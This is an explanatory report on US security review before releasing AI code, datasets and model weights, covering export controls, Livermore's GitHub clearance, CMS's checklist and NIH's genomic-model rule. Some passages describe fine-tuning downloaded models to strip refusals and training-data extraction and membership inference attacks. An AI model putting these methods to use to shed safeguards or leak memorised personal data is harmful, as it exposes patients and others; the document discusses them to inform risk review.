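# Security review of open-source AI code and models before release

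## What gets released, what is restricted, and why the check comes before publication

Release review is the check that code, data or an AI model has to pass before its owner makes it public. Government laboratories, health agencies, universities and AI companies all run such checks, under various names. Reviewers at a weapons laboratory look mainly for secrets in the files, while those at an AI company may care more about what a stranger could do with a model after downloading it. No single American statute governs release review. Reviewers apply some combination of export law, secrecy rules, privacy law, contracts and company policy, depending on what is in the release and who paid for the work.

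Suppose a team at an American university has trained a model to find bugs in software and now wants to put its repository, dataset and trained model online. The repository contains source code (the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it), configuration files, test files and a record of every earlier version. The dataset contains the few million snippets of code the model learned from, with bug reports attached, some of which came from a company that sponsors the project. The trained model is mostly one very large file of numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine the model's output for a given input, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on openly available models. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can operate the model.

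People tend to call an AI release "open source" regardless of which parts are public. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats data, source code and weights as separate components, each of which a developer can open or keep closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the training data and code stay private. The separation matters to a reviewer because a person can read source code and search a dataset, but can't find a name by reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights, even though a model may have memorised personal data during training.

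### Two questions

The reviewer has to check whether each component contains protected data or would give users a controlled capability. Protected data is data whose disclosure a law or agreement limits. A controlled capability is something that code or a model can do, or help a user do, that a law, contract or release policy restricts. The term "controlled capability" has no single legal definition, so a reviewer who uses it needs to name the law, contract or policy that applies.

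A release can pass on one question and fail on the other. Suppose the team's repository includes a short script that draws bar charts, and somebody tested it on a real list of the sponsor's customers and left the list in the folder. The script gives nobody a dangerous ability, but the team still cannot release the folder because it contains the list. Now suppose the team trained its model only on code that was already public, and a thorough search of every file finds no names, passwords or secrecy markings. The model might still be able to find unknown flaws in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits them.

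Nobel and colleagues give one real case of harmful contents and one of harmful use. Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset, which is a failure regardless of what the dataset could help anyone do. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and convincing phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J. Searching GPT-J's files for forbidden material would have been the wrong test for that kind of misuse.

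### What US rules restrict

Classified information, the most familiar category, is information that the government has formally designated as secret under Executive Order 13526. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of most export controls, uses that order to distinguish classified from unclassified information. Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not secret but that a law or policy still requires people to protect. A university team usually encounters this category through the terms of a federal contract. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts, links it to rising government concern about cybersecurity and predicts that more federal agencies will write restrictive security terms as a result.

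Export-controlled technology is harder to recognise because it often carries no marking. Two sets of regulations cover most of it. BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to items with both civilian and military uses and to purely commercial items. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to items on the US Munitions List and to the "technical data" needed to design, build or repair them. In the EAR, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

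Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, tells its staff that nearly every export of a Munitions List item needs a licence. Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. Items that fall under the EAR but appear on no control list are classed as EAR99. Berkeley Lab says this class covers most commercial products, which generally need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted party, or are meant for a prohibited use. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission administer separate nuclear rules.

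Personal data is information about identifiable people, such as health records, and is restricted by privacy law or the terms under which it was collected. Proprietary data belongs to a company or person who controls it through a confidentiality agreement or keeps it as a trade secret. Proprietary data is probably the most likely source of trouble for the bug-finding team, because the sponsor's bug reports may describe its unreleased products, and the team's right to use the reports for research does not automatically include a right to publish them.

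These categories deal almost entirely with the first question. Much less law addresses the second, and restrictions on what a model can do often come from the developer's own release policy. Export rules written for model weights date only from 2025.

### Deemed exports

BIS treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Even a conversation in a US laboratory can count as a deemed export. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that machines run.

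A deemed export is treated as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian national with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. Showing controlled source code to her in the United States counts as sending it to the UK, so the team needs a licence only if sending the code to the UK would need one. The ITAR are stricter and count every country in which the person holds or has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

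BIS bases the deemed export rule on the view that nothing passes on technical know-how as well as working side by side in a laboratory. In the 2016 rule, BIS explained that a foreign person with only theoretical access to technology has not received it, and that the release happens when someone or something reveals it. So if a foreign doctoral student has a password to the team's private repository, no export occurs until she opens the code. Because she will open it months before the public sees it, deemed exports matter even to a team that intends to publish everything.

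### The fundamental research and published exclusions

Most university teams never apply for a licence in this situation, because the fundamental research exclusion covers them. Under section 734.8 of the EAR, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results of fundamental research fall outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS's draft covered only "technology", but BIS added "software" in response to objections from thirty-two commenters, some arguing that researchers can write up a finding in computer language as well as in English.

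The exclusion covers results, not inputs, so any controlled software the sponsor gives the team stays controlled. It also depends heavily on who may stop publication. A sponsor may read the paper or code first to check that the researchers have not accidentally disclosed information it gave them, or to protect a patent if this delays publication only temporarily. Scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research centre keep the exclusion if the review follows an appropriate system that their institution has set up. But if the sponsor can choose to keep the results as trade secrets, the work is no longer fundamental research. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing a confidentiality agreement about the research, or letting a sponsor dictate which results they may publish, brings the work under export control.

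The published exclusion, in the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), takes unclassified technology and software out of the EAR once somebody has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting on a public website qualifies. So does sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's reviewers with the intention of making it public if the journal accepts it. Ordinary copyright, on which open-source licences rest, does not count as a restriction on dissemination. A licence that forbids users to pass the files on may count, and some AI licences do limit redistribution. A lawyer, rather than the person posting the files, should judge whether a particular licence defeats the exclusion.

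Encryption software in the EAR's main encryption category is one of two kinds of file that can stay under the EAR even after publication. It remains controlled unless it is publicly available object code and the matching source code meets a separate set of conditions. Under a note that BIS kept in 2016, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is. For controlled encryption software, BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* also counts causing a download abroad as an export, so a person who posts a download link could be exporting the software.

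The other exception covers files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. This is about the closest the published exclusion comes to the second review question, because a gun file stays controlled even when it is posted on the open internet, due to what a stranger can do with it. The exclusion has no similar exception for a model that writes malware.

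Stony Brook University's *Software, Source Code & Encryption* tells researchers not to assume that an open-source licence or a plan to publish is enough by itself to permit release.

### The right to publish

If publication takes an item out of the EAR, a team with controlled code could apparently escape the controls by posting the code. Several commenters raised this with BIS before it finished the 2016 rule. One said the wording seemed to let a person free controlled technology simply by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the posting. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. Another commenter noted that the definition did not address posting by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed and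 said that other laws address it.

The EAR do not require a publisher to have the right to publish, but almost every other applicable rule does. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of questions and answers issued under the same title as the rule, states that the EAR do not restrict anyone's ability to publish, but that a researcher who publishes in breach of a federal contract may face administrative, civil and possibly criminal penalties under other laws. One of its examples is a Defense Department contract that gives the department ninety days to review each paper. A researcher who ignores such terms and sends the results abroad as "fundamental research" risks penalties under the EAR too. The owner of proprietary data must also consent to its publication, a requirement Berkeley Lab applies even to the lowest category, EAR99. Classified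 material never qualifies for the EAR's exclusion for published material, which covers only "unclassified" material.

The ITAR make government approval part of the definition of public domain. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, one way material can enter the public domain is through unlimited release in any form, after the responsible government agency has approved it. This is the route that best fits a website. In 2015 the State Department proposed going further, with text reproduced by Export Law Blog that would have excluded from the public domain any technical data posted without official authorisation. The blog objected that a person who finds a picture of a fighter jet online cannot know whether any official approved it. The State Department left its public-domain definition out of its 2016 rules and planned a new proposal.

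So the team has to establish its right to publish before it can rely on the exclusion, which is the legal reason for reviewing before release. According to BIS's questions and answers, results that are withheld after review become subject to the EAR, whether the sponsor, the government or the researcher decided to withhold them. Only the withheld part changes status, and earlier exports are unaffected. If the bug-finding team keeps back one module as too sensitive, the rest of the project remains fundamental research, but the foreign student who helped write that module may need a licence before anyone shows her the next version.

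### Copies that nobody can recall

The other reason for checking first is that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer watch how people use it, block an account or switch the model off, as they could if they offered it only through a website. NTIA pointed out in its 2024 report that even if a hosting site takes the files down, people who already have them can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive takedown requests. Legal pressure may work somewhat better on very large or heavily used models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

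Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and then share the altered version. This takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from nothing. Closed models have similar weaknesses, since people trick them with clever prompts and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but the company running a closed model can still respond. In October 2025, open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nobel and colleagues cite.

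NTIA also found that most research on what these models can do uses models that have already been released, and provides relatively little information about future ones. Proof that a release was a mistake may therefore arrive only after the release. A pre-release test has to substitute for that missing evidence, and it is fair to be sceptical of how well it can. There is also dispute over how much any one model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

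The benefits of open release come from the same loss of control. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending records to the developer, which also means the developer cannot see misuse. Fine-tuning can strip out safeguards, but it also lets people adapt a model to a language its developers neglected, as researchers in Taiwan did. Independent researchers can examine the model instead of relying on the company's description, though they can rerun the training to check the claimed results only if the developer also publishes its data and code. Nobel and colleagues also note that Meta's Llama 3.1 matched leading proprietary systems at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital, and that conservationists use an open system called Wildbook to recognise individual animals in photographs and track endangered species.

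NTIA describes two options between full release and no release. In staged release, a developer publishes components gradually and watches for problems. In structured access, vetted researchers get the weights and the public does not. Both let the developer keep some ability to stop further access but give up some of the benefits of full release. Weights shared only with selected researchers may not count as available to the public without restriction, so a team using structured access may have to consider export licences that a team posting everything could ignore.

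## Lawrence Livermore: how a weapons laboratory clears code for GitHub

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, works to keep American nuclear weapons safe and effective. A contractor runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that handles the military uses of nuclear science. The laboratory also gives away a lot of software. It put its first project on GitHub, a website where developers share code, in October 2008 and its thousandth on 30 March 2024. Two of the better-known projects are Spack, which installs programs on supercomputers, and zfp, which compresses scientific data. Over half of the software the laboratory produces is open source, according to its *Picking an Open Source License at LLNL*. It uses some of the rest only internally and licenses some to outside partners, as its *About the LLNL Software Catalog*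 explains.

### Before the first upload

In a hypothetical case, a Livermore physicist has written a small program that draws pictures of simulation results, and she wants to move its repository from an internal laboratory server to GitHub. To test the program, she copied in an input file from a colleague's weapons calculation, and the file is still in the test folder.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *FAQ* for its developers, which was online in June 2026, tells staff to get approval through the laboratory's Information Management process before they upload anything to GitHub, even to a private repository. Files in a private repository are still on GitHub's servers rather than the laboratory's. The FAQ compares what staff may upload to what they could put in an email. It bars classified, export-controlled and controlled unclassified information, a special class of sensitive nuclear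 information, health records, personal data, and anything a company supplied in confidence.

Livermore staff submit code through an internal system called eSoftware. Ian Lee, a computer engineer who led the work on the lab's release policy, described the process in a poster for staff. *Releasing Open Source Software at the Lab* lists four reviewers who check code in eSoftware for licensing and release: a derivative classifier, the directorate that funded the work, the Innovation and Partnerships Office, and the Office of Classification and Export Control.

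### What the four reviewers look for

The poster doesn't list each reviewer's questions, but other documents make most of them fairly clear.

A derivative classifier is authorized to decide whether a document contains classified information by comparing it with existing guidance on what is classified. The classifier would probably pass the physicist's drawing code quickly but stop at the input file, since the dimensions or materials in it might describe a real weapon part. A code comment that mentions a particular weapon could also hold up the review. According to the FAQ, developers who are unsure about a file should ask a derivative classifier or the Information Management staff.

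Only particular people hold this authority, so a signature from anyone else is invalid. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022), addressed to the Los Alamos field office, examined an allegation that someone had signed a document as a derivative classifier without that authority. It made four recommendations for ensuring that only authorised people carry out such reviews.

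The funding directorate presumably checks that the sponsor agrees to open-source release. By 2020, the NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme and the Energy Department's Office of Science had approved release in advance for everything they funded, according to *Open Source at LLNL* (Lee, 2020). Code with a different sponsor would need its own approval.

The Innovation and Partnerships Office handles intellectual property. It also runs a public portal where companies can license Livermore's proprietary software, according to ExecutiveGov's *LLNL Launches Software Licensing Portal to Facilitate Faster Technology Transfer*, so it probably asks whether the laboratory would rather license the code commercially. It probably also asks whether the laboratory has already promised rights to someone else, for example under a cooperative research agreement with a company.

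The Office of Classification and Export Control must determine whether any export regulation covers the code. Under the ITAR, the State Department's arms export rules, even unclassified software counts as technical data if it relates directly to a defence article. A general-purpose plotting program is unlikely to qualify, but a program that models how an explosive charge behaves might.

Los Alamos, an NNSA laboratory in New Mexico, also has an export control team that reviews code its staff have written. Its training material, *Export Control Overview* (Scarlett, 2023), states that Los Alamos code is exempt from export control once the laboratory has approved it for open-source release and put it on GitHub.

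Livermore's May 2019 policy, summarised in Lee's slides, included a faster route for uncontroversial code. The code had to fall within certain broad subject areas and could not be an application with possible commercial value. It could not be subject to cooperative research agreements or other intellectual property deals, and its sponsor had to have given blanket approval. Lee listed the MIT, BSD-3, LGPL-2.1 and GPL-2.0 licences as the easiest to get approved. The physicist's plotting program, without the input file, would have been a good candidate for this route if one of the two sponsors had paid for it.

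### Release number, licence and catalogue entry

Once the reviewers approve the code, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives it a release number beginning with LLNL-CODE. Under its instructions for marking source code, the laboratory requires three files at the top level of every repository. The README must show the release number. The NOTICE file carries a standard statement of the laboratory's role and a disclaimer. The LICENSE file contains the open-source licence. For standard licences, the developer may change only the copyright year. If the reviewers approved a less common licence, the Innovation and Partnerships Office supplies the text.

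The physicist can now create the public GitHub page. If she creates it in the laboratory's GitHub organisation, Livermore's software catalogue will add it automatically at the next update.

The last step is an entry in DOE CODE, which the Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) describes as a search tool for code that the Energy Department has funded. OSTI manages the department's research output. DOE CODE gives the program a digital object identifier, the same kind of permanent reference that journal articles have, so other researchers can cite it. Livermore's documents differ on who makes the entry. The FAQ tells developers to submit their repositories, while the marking instructions say the Information Management team does it after issuing the release number. A developer would be wise to check that the entry appears in DOE CODE.

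The FAQ confirms that the Information Management review, the release number, the licence and the DOE CODE entry were still part of the process in 2026. The list of four reviewers and the fast route are less certain. The list comes from Lee's undated poster, which is probably several years old, judging by its count of nearly 700 Livermore packages. The fast route comes from the 2020 slides. Both may well still hold, but a developer should confirm them with the laboratory.

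### DOE Order 471.7

Livermore would have to do much of this review even without a policy of its own. DOE Order 471.7 sets the Energy Department's rules for controlled unclassified information. The department approved it in February 2022 to replace an older order on a marking called Official Use Only, and the order's official page (Department of Energy, *DOE O 471.7, Controlled Unclassified Information*, 2022) lists it as current.

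The order requires staff to review every document for controlled unclassified information before public release, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Best Management Practices for Releasing ITAR Technology into the Public Domain*. Export-controlled information is one kind of controlled unclassified information, so the review has to include an export check. If the reviewer finds controlled information, someone must remove it or officially lift the control before the document is released. The physicist could replace her input file with a harmless one.

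Stricter rules apply to the sensitive nuclear information on Livermore's list, officially called unclassified controlled nuclear information, which covers certain design and security details of nuclear facilities, materials and weapons. The Department of Energy's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), a chapter of its headquarters security manual, explains that the Atomic Energy Act controls this information and that the detailed rules are in a federal regulation and a separate order. Anyone who thinks a document may contain such information must show it to a designated reviewing official before finalising it, filing it or sending it outside their organisation. Nobody may post the information on a public website. A file that passes the classification check could still fail this review, for instance if it gave the layout of the alarms around a storage building.

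Another order, the Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), or Order 241.1D, covers scientific results in general, including software. It replaced a 2024 version in August 2026. It directs laboratories to make results public as soon as practicable, subject to the same restrictions. It also requires a contractor to notify the sponsoring programme office before publishing completed research on any topic the department's risk matrix lists as restricted.

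These orders apply to a laboratory's staff indirectly, by binding the contractor through a document written into its contract. Under Order 241.1D, when the department cancels an order, the old requirements stay in force until somebody changes the contract. A laboratory can therefore be following rules that the department has replaced. Scarlett's 2023 training slides still taught Los Alamos staff to use the Official Use Only marking, more than a year after the department had abolished it.

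### Later changes and outside contributors

Software on GitHub keeps changing after its first version is approved. Livermore's FAQ says the release policy applies to "both initial release and incremental contributions", but it doesn't say how big a change has to be before it needs review. In a typical month, about 150 people work on Spack and the project merges between 300 and 600 changes, its leader Todd Gamblin said in the lab's article on its thousandth project. If all four reviewers had to approve each change, work on Spack would probably stop. The lab presumably relies heavily on developers to notice when a change brings in something new, such as a data file from another project.

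Contributors from outside the laboratory follow the usual open-source process. They copy the repository, edit the copy and send a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the original. A project maintainer then accepts or rejects it. A stranger's code is unlikely to contain Livermore's secrets, so the maintainer worries instead that it may be faulty or malicious. Lee said in the same article that many teams use automated checks and limit access to contributors they trust. Rarely used projects carry little risk, but heavily used ones need close inspection of each contribution.

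Teams can also give an outsider "write" access to a single repository, which lets them make changes directly. The laboratory wants such people listed as outside collaborators rather than as members of its GitHub organisation.

Incoming code also raises the legal question of whether the contributor had the right to give it away. Livermore normally assumes that a contribution comes under the same licence as the project. A team that wants more assurance can ask contributors to sign off on a Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they are authorised to make the contribution. The laboratory recommends against this for most projects because the extra step may deter contributors.

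Livermore staff also send code to projects the laboratory doesn't own. Under the 2019 policy they first had to email a laboratory address with details of the project. Lee's slides list the questions they had to answer:

- Is the work unclassified, and is any of it export controlled?
- Does the sponsor accept open source, and does the project use an approved licence?
- Does the project require a contributor licence agreement, a contract that sets out what rights it gets in the code?
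- Is there a conflict of interest, and does the laboratory have a business need for the contribution?
- Are the contributions "incremental"?

When a Livermore physicist fixes a bug in another project's plotting library, the fix is Livermore's work and will be public as soon as that project accepts it, even though she might not think of it as a release. The 2026 FAQ applies the same reasoning to whole projects, so code that a team develops for Livermore but keeps under another GitHub organisation still needs the laboratory's review and a release number.

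### Trained models

The FAQ doesn't mention trained models, but its rule covers "all information produced by LLNL". That is broad enough to include model weights, so a team that wanted to post them on the laboratory's GitHub would presumably go through the same process as the physicist.

That process may not catch much. A derivative classifier can recognise a secret dimension in an input file but can't read a weights file the same way. The classifier would have to ask whether the team had trained the model on classified simulations, and perhaps try to get the model to reproduce some of them. The FAQ's list of barred content doesn't cover a model's dangerous abilities, except where export law applies to the model.

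### How much the review slows people down

Livermore's guidance gives no typical review time, and the laboratory hasn't said how many releases its reviewers refuse or send back for changes, so the burden on developers is hard to measure. In 2016 Lee told FedScoop (*How one national lab is opening up code without compromising national security*) that the biggest challenge was getting more people to the point where they could contribute, which he blamed on the need to check for export control and classification problems. Things have probably improved since then. The 2020 slides introduce the eSoftware system with the words "No more DVDs!", which suggests that developers used to submit their code on discs. By 2024 Lee was describing a streamlined process that he had designed to include all the proper reviews without getting in the way. A survey of the developers who use the process would be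 better evidence than its designer's account.

### The inspector general's report on export control

The most detailed outside look at how these laboratories review material for release covers research papers rather than code. On 26 February 2024, somebody complained to the Energy Department inspector general's hotline that NNSA laboratories were publishing research in violation of the ITAR and the department's own orders. The inspector general's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025, DOE-OIG-25-28) reports the results of a year-long inspection. The inspectors examined three papers from Los Alamos and one article from Livermore, whose titles the report does not give, and did not substantiate the allegation.

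The Livermore article was the simpler case. Several laboratory offices, including classification and export control, had reviewed it and concluded that it contained no export-controlled information.

Los Alamos's own reviewers had found ITAR information in all three papers, but the laboratory published them under an exemption, section 125.4(b)(13) of the ITAR. The exemption covers technical data approved for release by the "cognizant" US department or agency, or by a particular Defense Department office, now the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR). Los Alamos had sent the papers to DOPSR, which approved them, so the inspectors found that the laboratory had complied with the exemption.

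NNSA officials were unhappy with this route. They accepted that the ITAR allow the use of DOPSR in some cases, but said DOPSR has no authority to interpret what the ITAR cover or decide whether a paper contains ITAR information. DOPSR reviews papers for national security concerns, and a paper can raise none and still contain data that the State Department controls. The officials had been advising the laboratories' export control officers to go to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which administers the ITAR. They said they could advise the contractors but not order them to use a particular process. Laboratory staff answered that the laboratory, as an ITAR-registered entity, was entitled to use the exemptions in the regulation.

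The inspectors reported that there was no guidance on the point specific to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), although the agency's undated guide to ITAR releases takes much the same position as the officials. The guide follows the State Department in reading the "cognizant" agency as the one with legal authority over the spread of the information. That would probably be the Energy Department for information on the nuclear fuel cycle, but it is the State Department for anything on the Munitions List, even if the Energy Department paid for the research. The guide applies this reading to high explosives, a field in which the State Department holds that no research counts as fundamental.

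The laboratories seem to have the better case based on the wording alone. The exemption names the Defense Department office separately, after an "or", so that office's approval should be enough whichever agency is cognizant. The guide quotes this wording but doesn't explain why the part after the "or" wouldn't count. The officials' point about authority is stronger when a laboratory is unsure whether the ITAR apply and takes DOPSR's approval as the answer. It applies less to the three papers, because Los Alamos itself had already identified the ITAR information.

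According to Scarlett, Los Alamos violated the ITAR in 2017 when an employee included restricted data in a paper on high explosives. The data came from a database with a restrictive marking and belonged to branches of the Defense Department, which had not approved its publication. According to NNSA's guide, a laboratory must report a wilful violation to the Justice Department as well as the State Department. The inspectors didn't examine any software, but the ITAR's definition of technical data includes some software, so a GitHub release could raise the same problem.

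Los Alamos and Livermore send only a small share of their publications through DOPSR. Los Alamos sent 94 of 12,263 in 2024 (under 1 per cent), and Livermore sent 96 of 1,202 in fiscal year 2024 (8 per cent). The totals are so far apart that the two laboratories may not have been counting the same things. If the State Department rejected the DOPSR route, up to 190 papers a year might need another form of approval.

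The inspector general recommended that the field offices overseeing the two laboratories ask the State Department for an official advisory opinion on whether DOPSR may approve such releases, and then follow it. It also suggested that NNSA's acting administrator ask the same question for all NNSA research, since other laboratories might be doing the same. Management agreed fully with the recommendations and said NNSA's export control office would help the field offices submit their requests by 31 December 2025. It also said NNSA would take any action the State Department's answer required.

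## Medicare's code checklist and NIH's genomic data: keeping personal data out of code and weights

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs public health insurance for older, disabled and low-income Americans. It holds medical and billing records on tens of millions of people and also publishes software. Its reviewers worry mostly about patients' privacy, rather than about weapons as Livermore's do.

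Suppose a CMS team wants to publish a tool it built to spot hospitals billing twice for the same treatment. The tool consists of an ordinary program and a small language model that the team trained on notes attached to old claims. CMS has a detailed checklist for the program, but the checklist would miss most of what could be wrong with the model.

### The outbound checklist

CMS calls publishing its code "outbounding". In the process CMS outlines for its developers, a team first places its project in one of five tiers, ranging from a private experiment to a project governed by an outside community. The tier determines which documents the repository must contain. The team then weighs the benefits of release against the security, financial and privacy risks. Agency developers review the code independently, and the team tests it with open-source analysis tools. The last step, called "Flip the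 Switch", comes after the metadata and the sign-off and makes the repository public.

The sign-off form, CMS's *Risk Acceptance and Exemption Criteria of Open Sourcing*, is mostly a checklist, and CMS still marks it as a work in progress. The team has to confirm that the project contains no personally identifiable or health information, creates no identifiable risk to anyone's privacy, and contains no keys or credentials for CMS systems. Old versions of a file matter as much as the current one, because anyone who downloads the repository can search its history for a deleted password.

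Another box confirms that the project doesn't interface with any internal CMS system. The billing program fails this check if it reads from the claims database. Even if the connecting code holds no patient data, it could show an attacker the database's name and how to query it. The remaining boxes cover national security systems, intelligence agencies, material exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and anything whose release would violate export regulations, the rules on classified information or the Transportation Security Administration's rules on sensitive information. A billing tool should pass these easily, though a program with its own encryption code might need closer review.

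According to Medicare's checklist, a team that can tick every box goes straight to release, and a team that can't must get approval from named reviewers. The form has spaces for three code reviewers, an information system security officer, a technical approver and two business owners. The business owner, the official responsible for the system, signs the risk acceptance.

The security officer makes a recommendation, and the official whose programme wants the release accepts the risk. That official probably understands the software best but may also have the most to gain from publishing it. A signature cannot make it lawful to publish health records or export-controlled code. CMS's documents differ slightly on who needs signatures. Its outline lists sign-off as a step for every project, so a careful team would collect signatures even if it had ticked every box.

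CMS's *Business Rules and Recommended Practices* also requires developers to check for ordinary security flaws. They must have the code they release peer reviewed and include vulnerability checks in the automated build process. Until the review is complete, they can either keep the code in an internal repository or run public checking services on every change to a public one. The internal repository is safer for a project that handles health records, because a patient's name found by a scan of a public repository has already been exposed.

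### What the SHARE IT Act requires

Many of the boxes come from the U.S. Congress's *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), or SHARE IT Act, which became law on 23 December 2024. It requires each agency to own its custom-developed code, keep it in at least one public or private repository, and give federal employees a way to access it. Only the metadata has to be public, including whether the code came from a contract and where it is stored. CMS puts this information in a file called code.json. The billing team could therefore comply by keeping its program in a private repository and publishing the metadata.

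Custom-developed code is code that federal employees write as part of their jobs or that the government pays a contractor to write. Commercial software and throwaway experiments are excluded. Data analysis code is included, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department, so the scripts that trained the billing model are probably covered.

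It is less clear whether the Act covers the weights. The Act defines source code as commands in a programming language that a computer can execute, which doesn't describe a file of numbers. But agencies must also store the "artifacts" they need to build and deploy their code, and these may include the weights, since the billing program can't run without its model. The answer has little effect on publication, because a private repository would satisfy the Act either way.

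CMS's *Exemptions* tells staff that the Act has four exemptions and then gives them the same boxes without numbering the exemptions. HHS does number them:

1. code developed primarily for a national security system
2. code developed by part of the intelligence community
3. code that "falls under the Freedom of Information Act"
4. code identified by the agency's chief information officer

HHS's wording of the third exemption is nearly backwards. Most government records fall under the Freedom of Information Act, but the SHARE IT Act exempts only code that an agency could withhold under that law's exceptions. The chief information officer can use the fourth exemption only if another law or regulation, such as the export rules, prohibits the agency from providing the code, or if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to someone's privacy, though HHS's list makes this exemption sound discretionary.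 The SHARE IT Act also exempts classified code, which HHS's list leaves out.

HHS's *Exemptions* has a longer checklist than CMS's, adding patent restrictions, risks to the agency's systems, staff or mission, and a decision by the chief information officer that the national interest requires an exemption. HHS takes the patent item from a 2016 White House policy on federal source code. The SHARE IT Act doesn't list any of these additions as a separate exemption. They may be good reasons to keep code off the public internet, but they are weaker reasons to keep it from other federal agencies.

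Each agency's chief information officer must report its exemptions every year with a short justification, and the federal Office of Electronic Government must publish a list of those the officers granted at their discretion. A team does not need an exemption or a justification to store its code privately.

HHS says the Act covers only code created on or after 21 July 2025, the deadline for agencies to have their repositories ready. But the Act itself covers code that employees have "developed or revised" since about a month before that date, so an old billing program could come under the Act as soon as somebody updates it.

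### Why a clean repository doesn't make a clean model

The billing team can delete its test claims, remove its passwords and scan for strings formatted like Social Security numbers, but none of this affects the weights. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, and training adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how doctors abbreviate diagnoses. But if a passage is unusual or appears many times, the model may learn the passage itself, which is called memorisation.

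Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text it memorised during training. An attacker might type the start of a claim note and see whether the model completes it with a real patient's details. The attacker needs only the model and a good guess at how the note begins, not the training file.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues measured this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for passages covering about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4 per cent for an earlier Llama model of similar size. This is a strict test, since a model has to give each correct token a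 probability of nearly 99 per cent, on average, to have an even chance of getting 50 in a row. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

Harry Potter is close to a worst case for memorisation because the internet is full of copies and quotations, whereas a patient's note may appear in the training data only once. But a team with a small medical dataset often trains on it many times, which makes memorisation more likely. The method also requires the probability of each token, which anyone can calculate with downloaded weights but a company running a closed model can hide.

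Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. One way is to check whether the model assigns the record a higher probability than similar records it wasn't trained on. The attack works poorly on large language models trained on each text only once or twice, and better on models trained repeatedly on little data. The answer can be damaging even though the attacker extracts nothing. If a model was trained only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

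A team can run these attacks on its own model before release. A successful attack reveals a problem, but even if every attack fails, a better one may still work after release.

### NIH's rule for genomic models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has a rule for the model itself. Its repositories hold human genomes, often with health information attached, under "controlled access". Researchers apply for particular data and become "Approved Users" once NIH approves their project. NIH's 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy and the Data Use Certification limit what these users can share. The certification is an agreement that forbids them to pass the data or any "Data Derivatives" to people not named in the application without NIH's written approval.

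On 28 March 2025, NIH applied this agreement to AI through its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081). NIH counts a generative model that an Approved User develops with the data, including its parameters, as a Data Derivative. Approved Users may share such a model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users. They may not keep it when the project closes, though they can ask to renew an expiring project and continue using it. They also may not paste the data into a public AI tool.

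The notice is somewhat inconsistent. NIH first warns that training generative models on the data, or keeping or sharing those models, may risk disclosure and "thus, violates" the agreement. It later lets Approved Users continue developing them if NIH has approved the use. Researchers can probably rely on the later passage because it is more specific, but it would be safer to mention generative AI in their applications.

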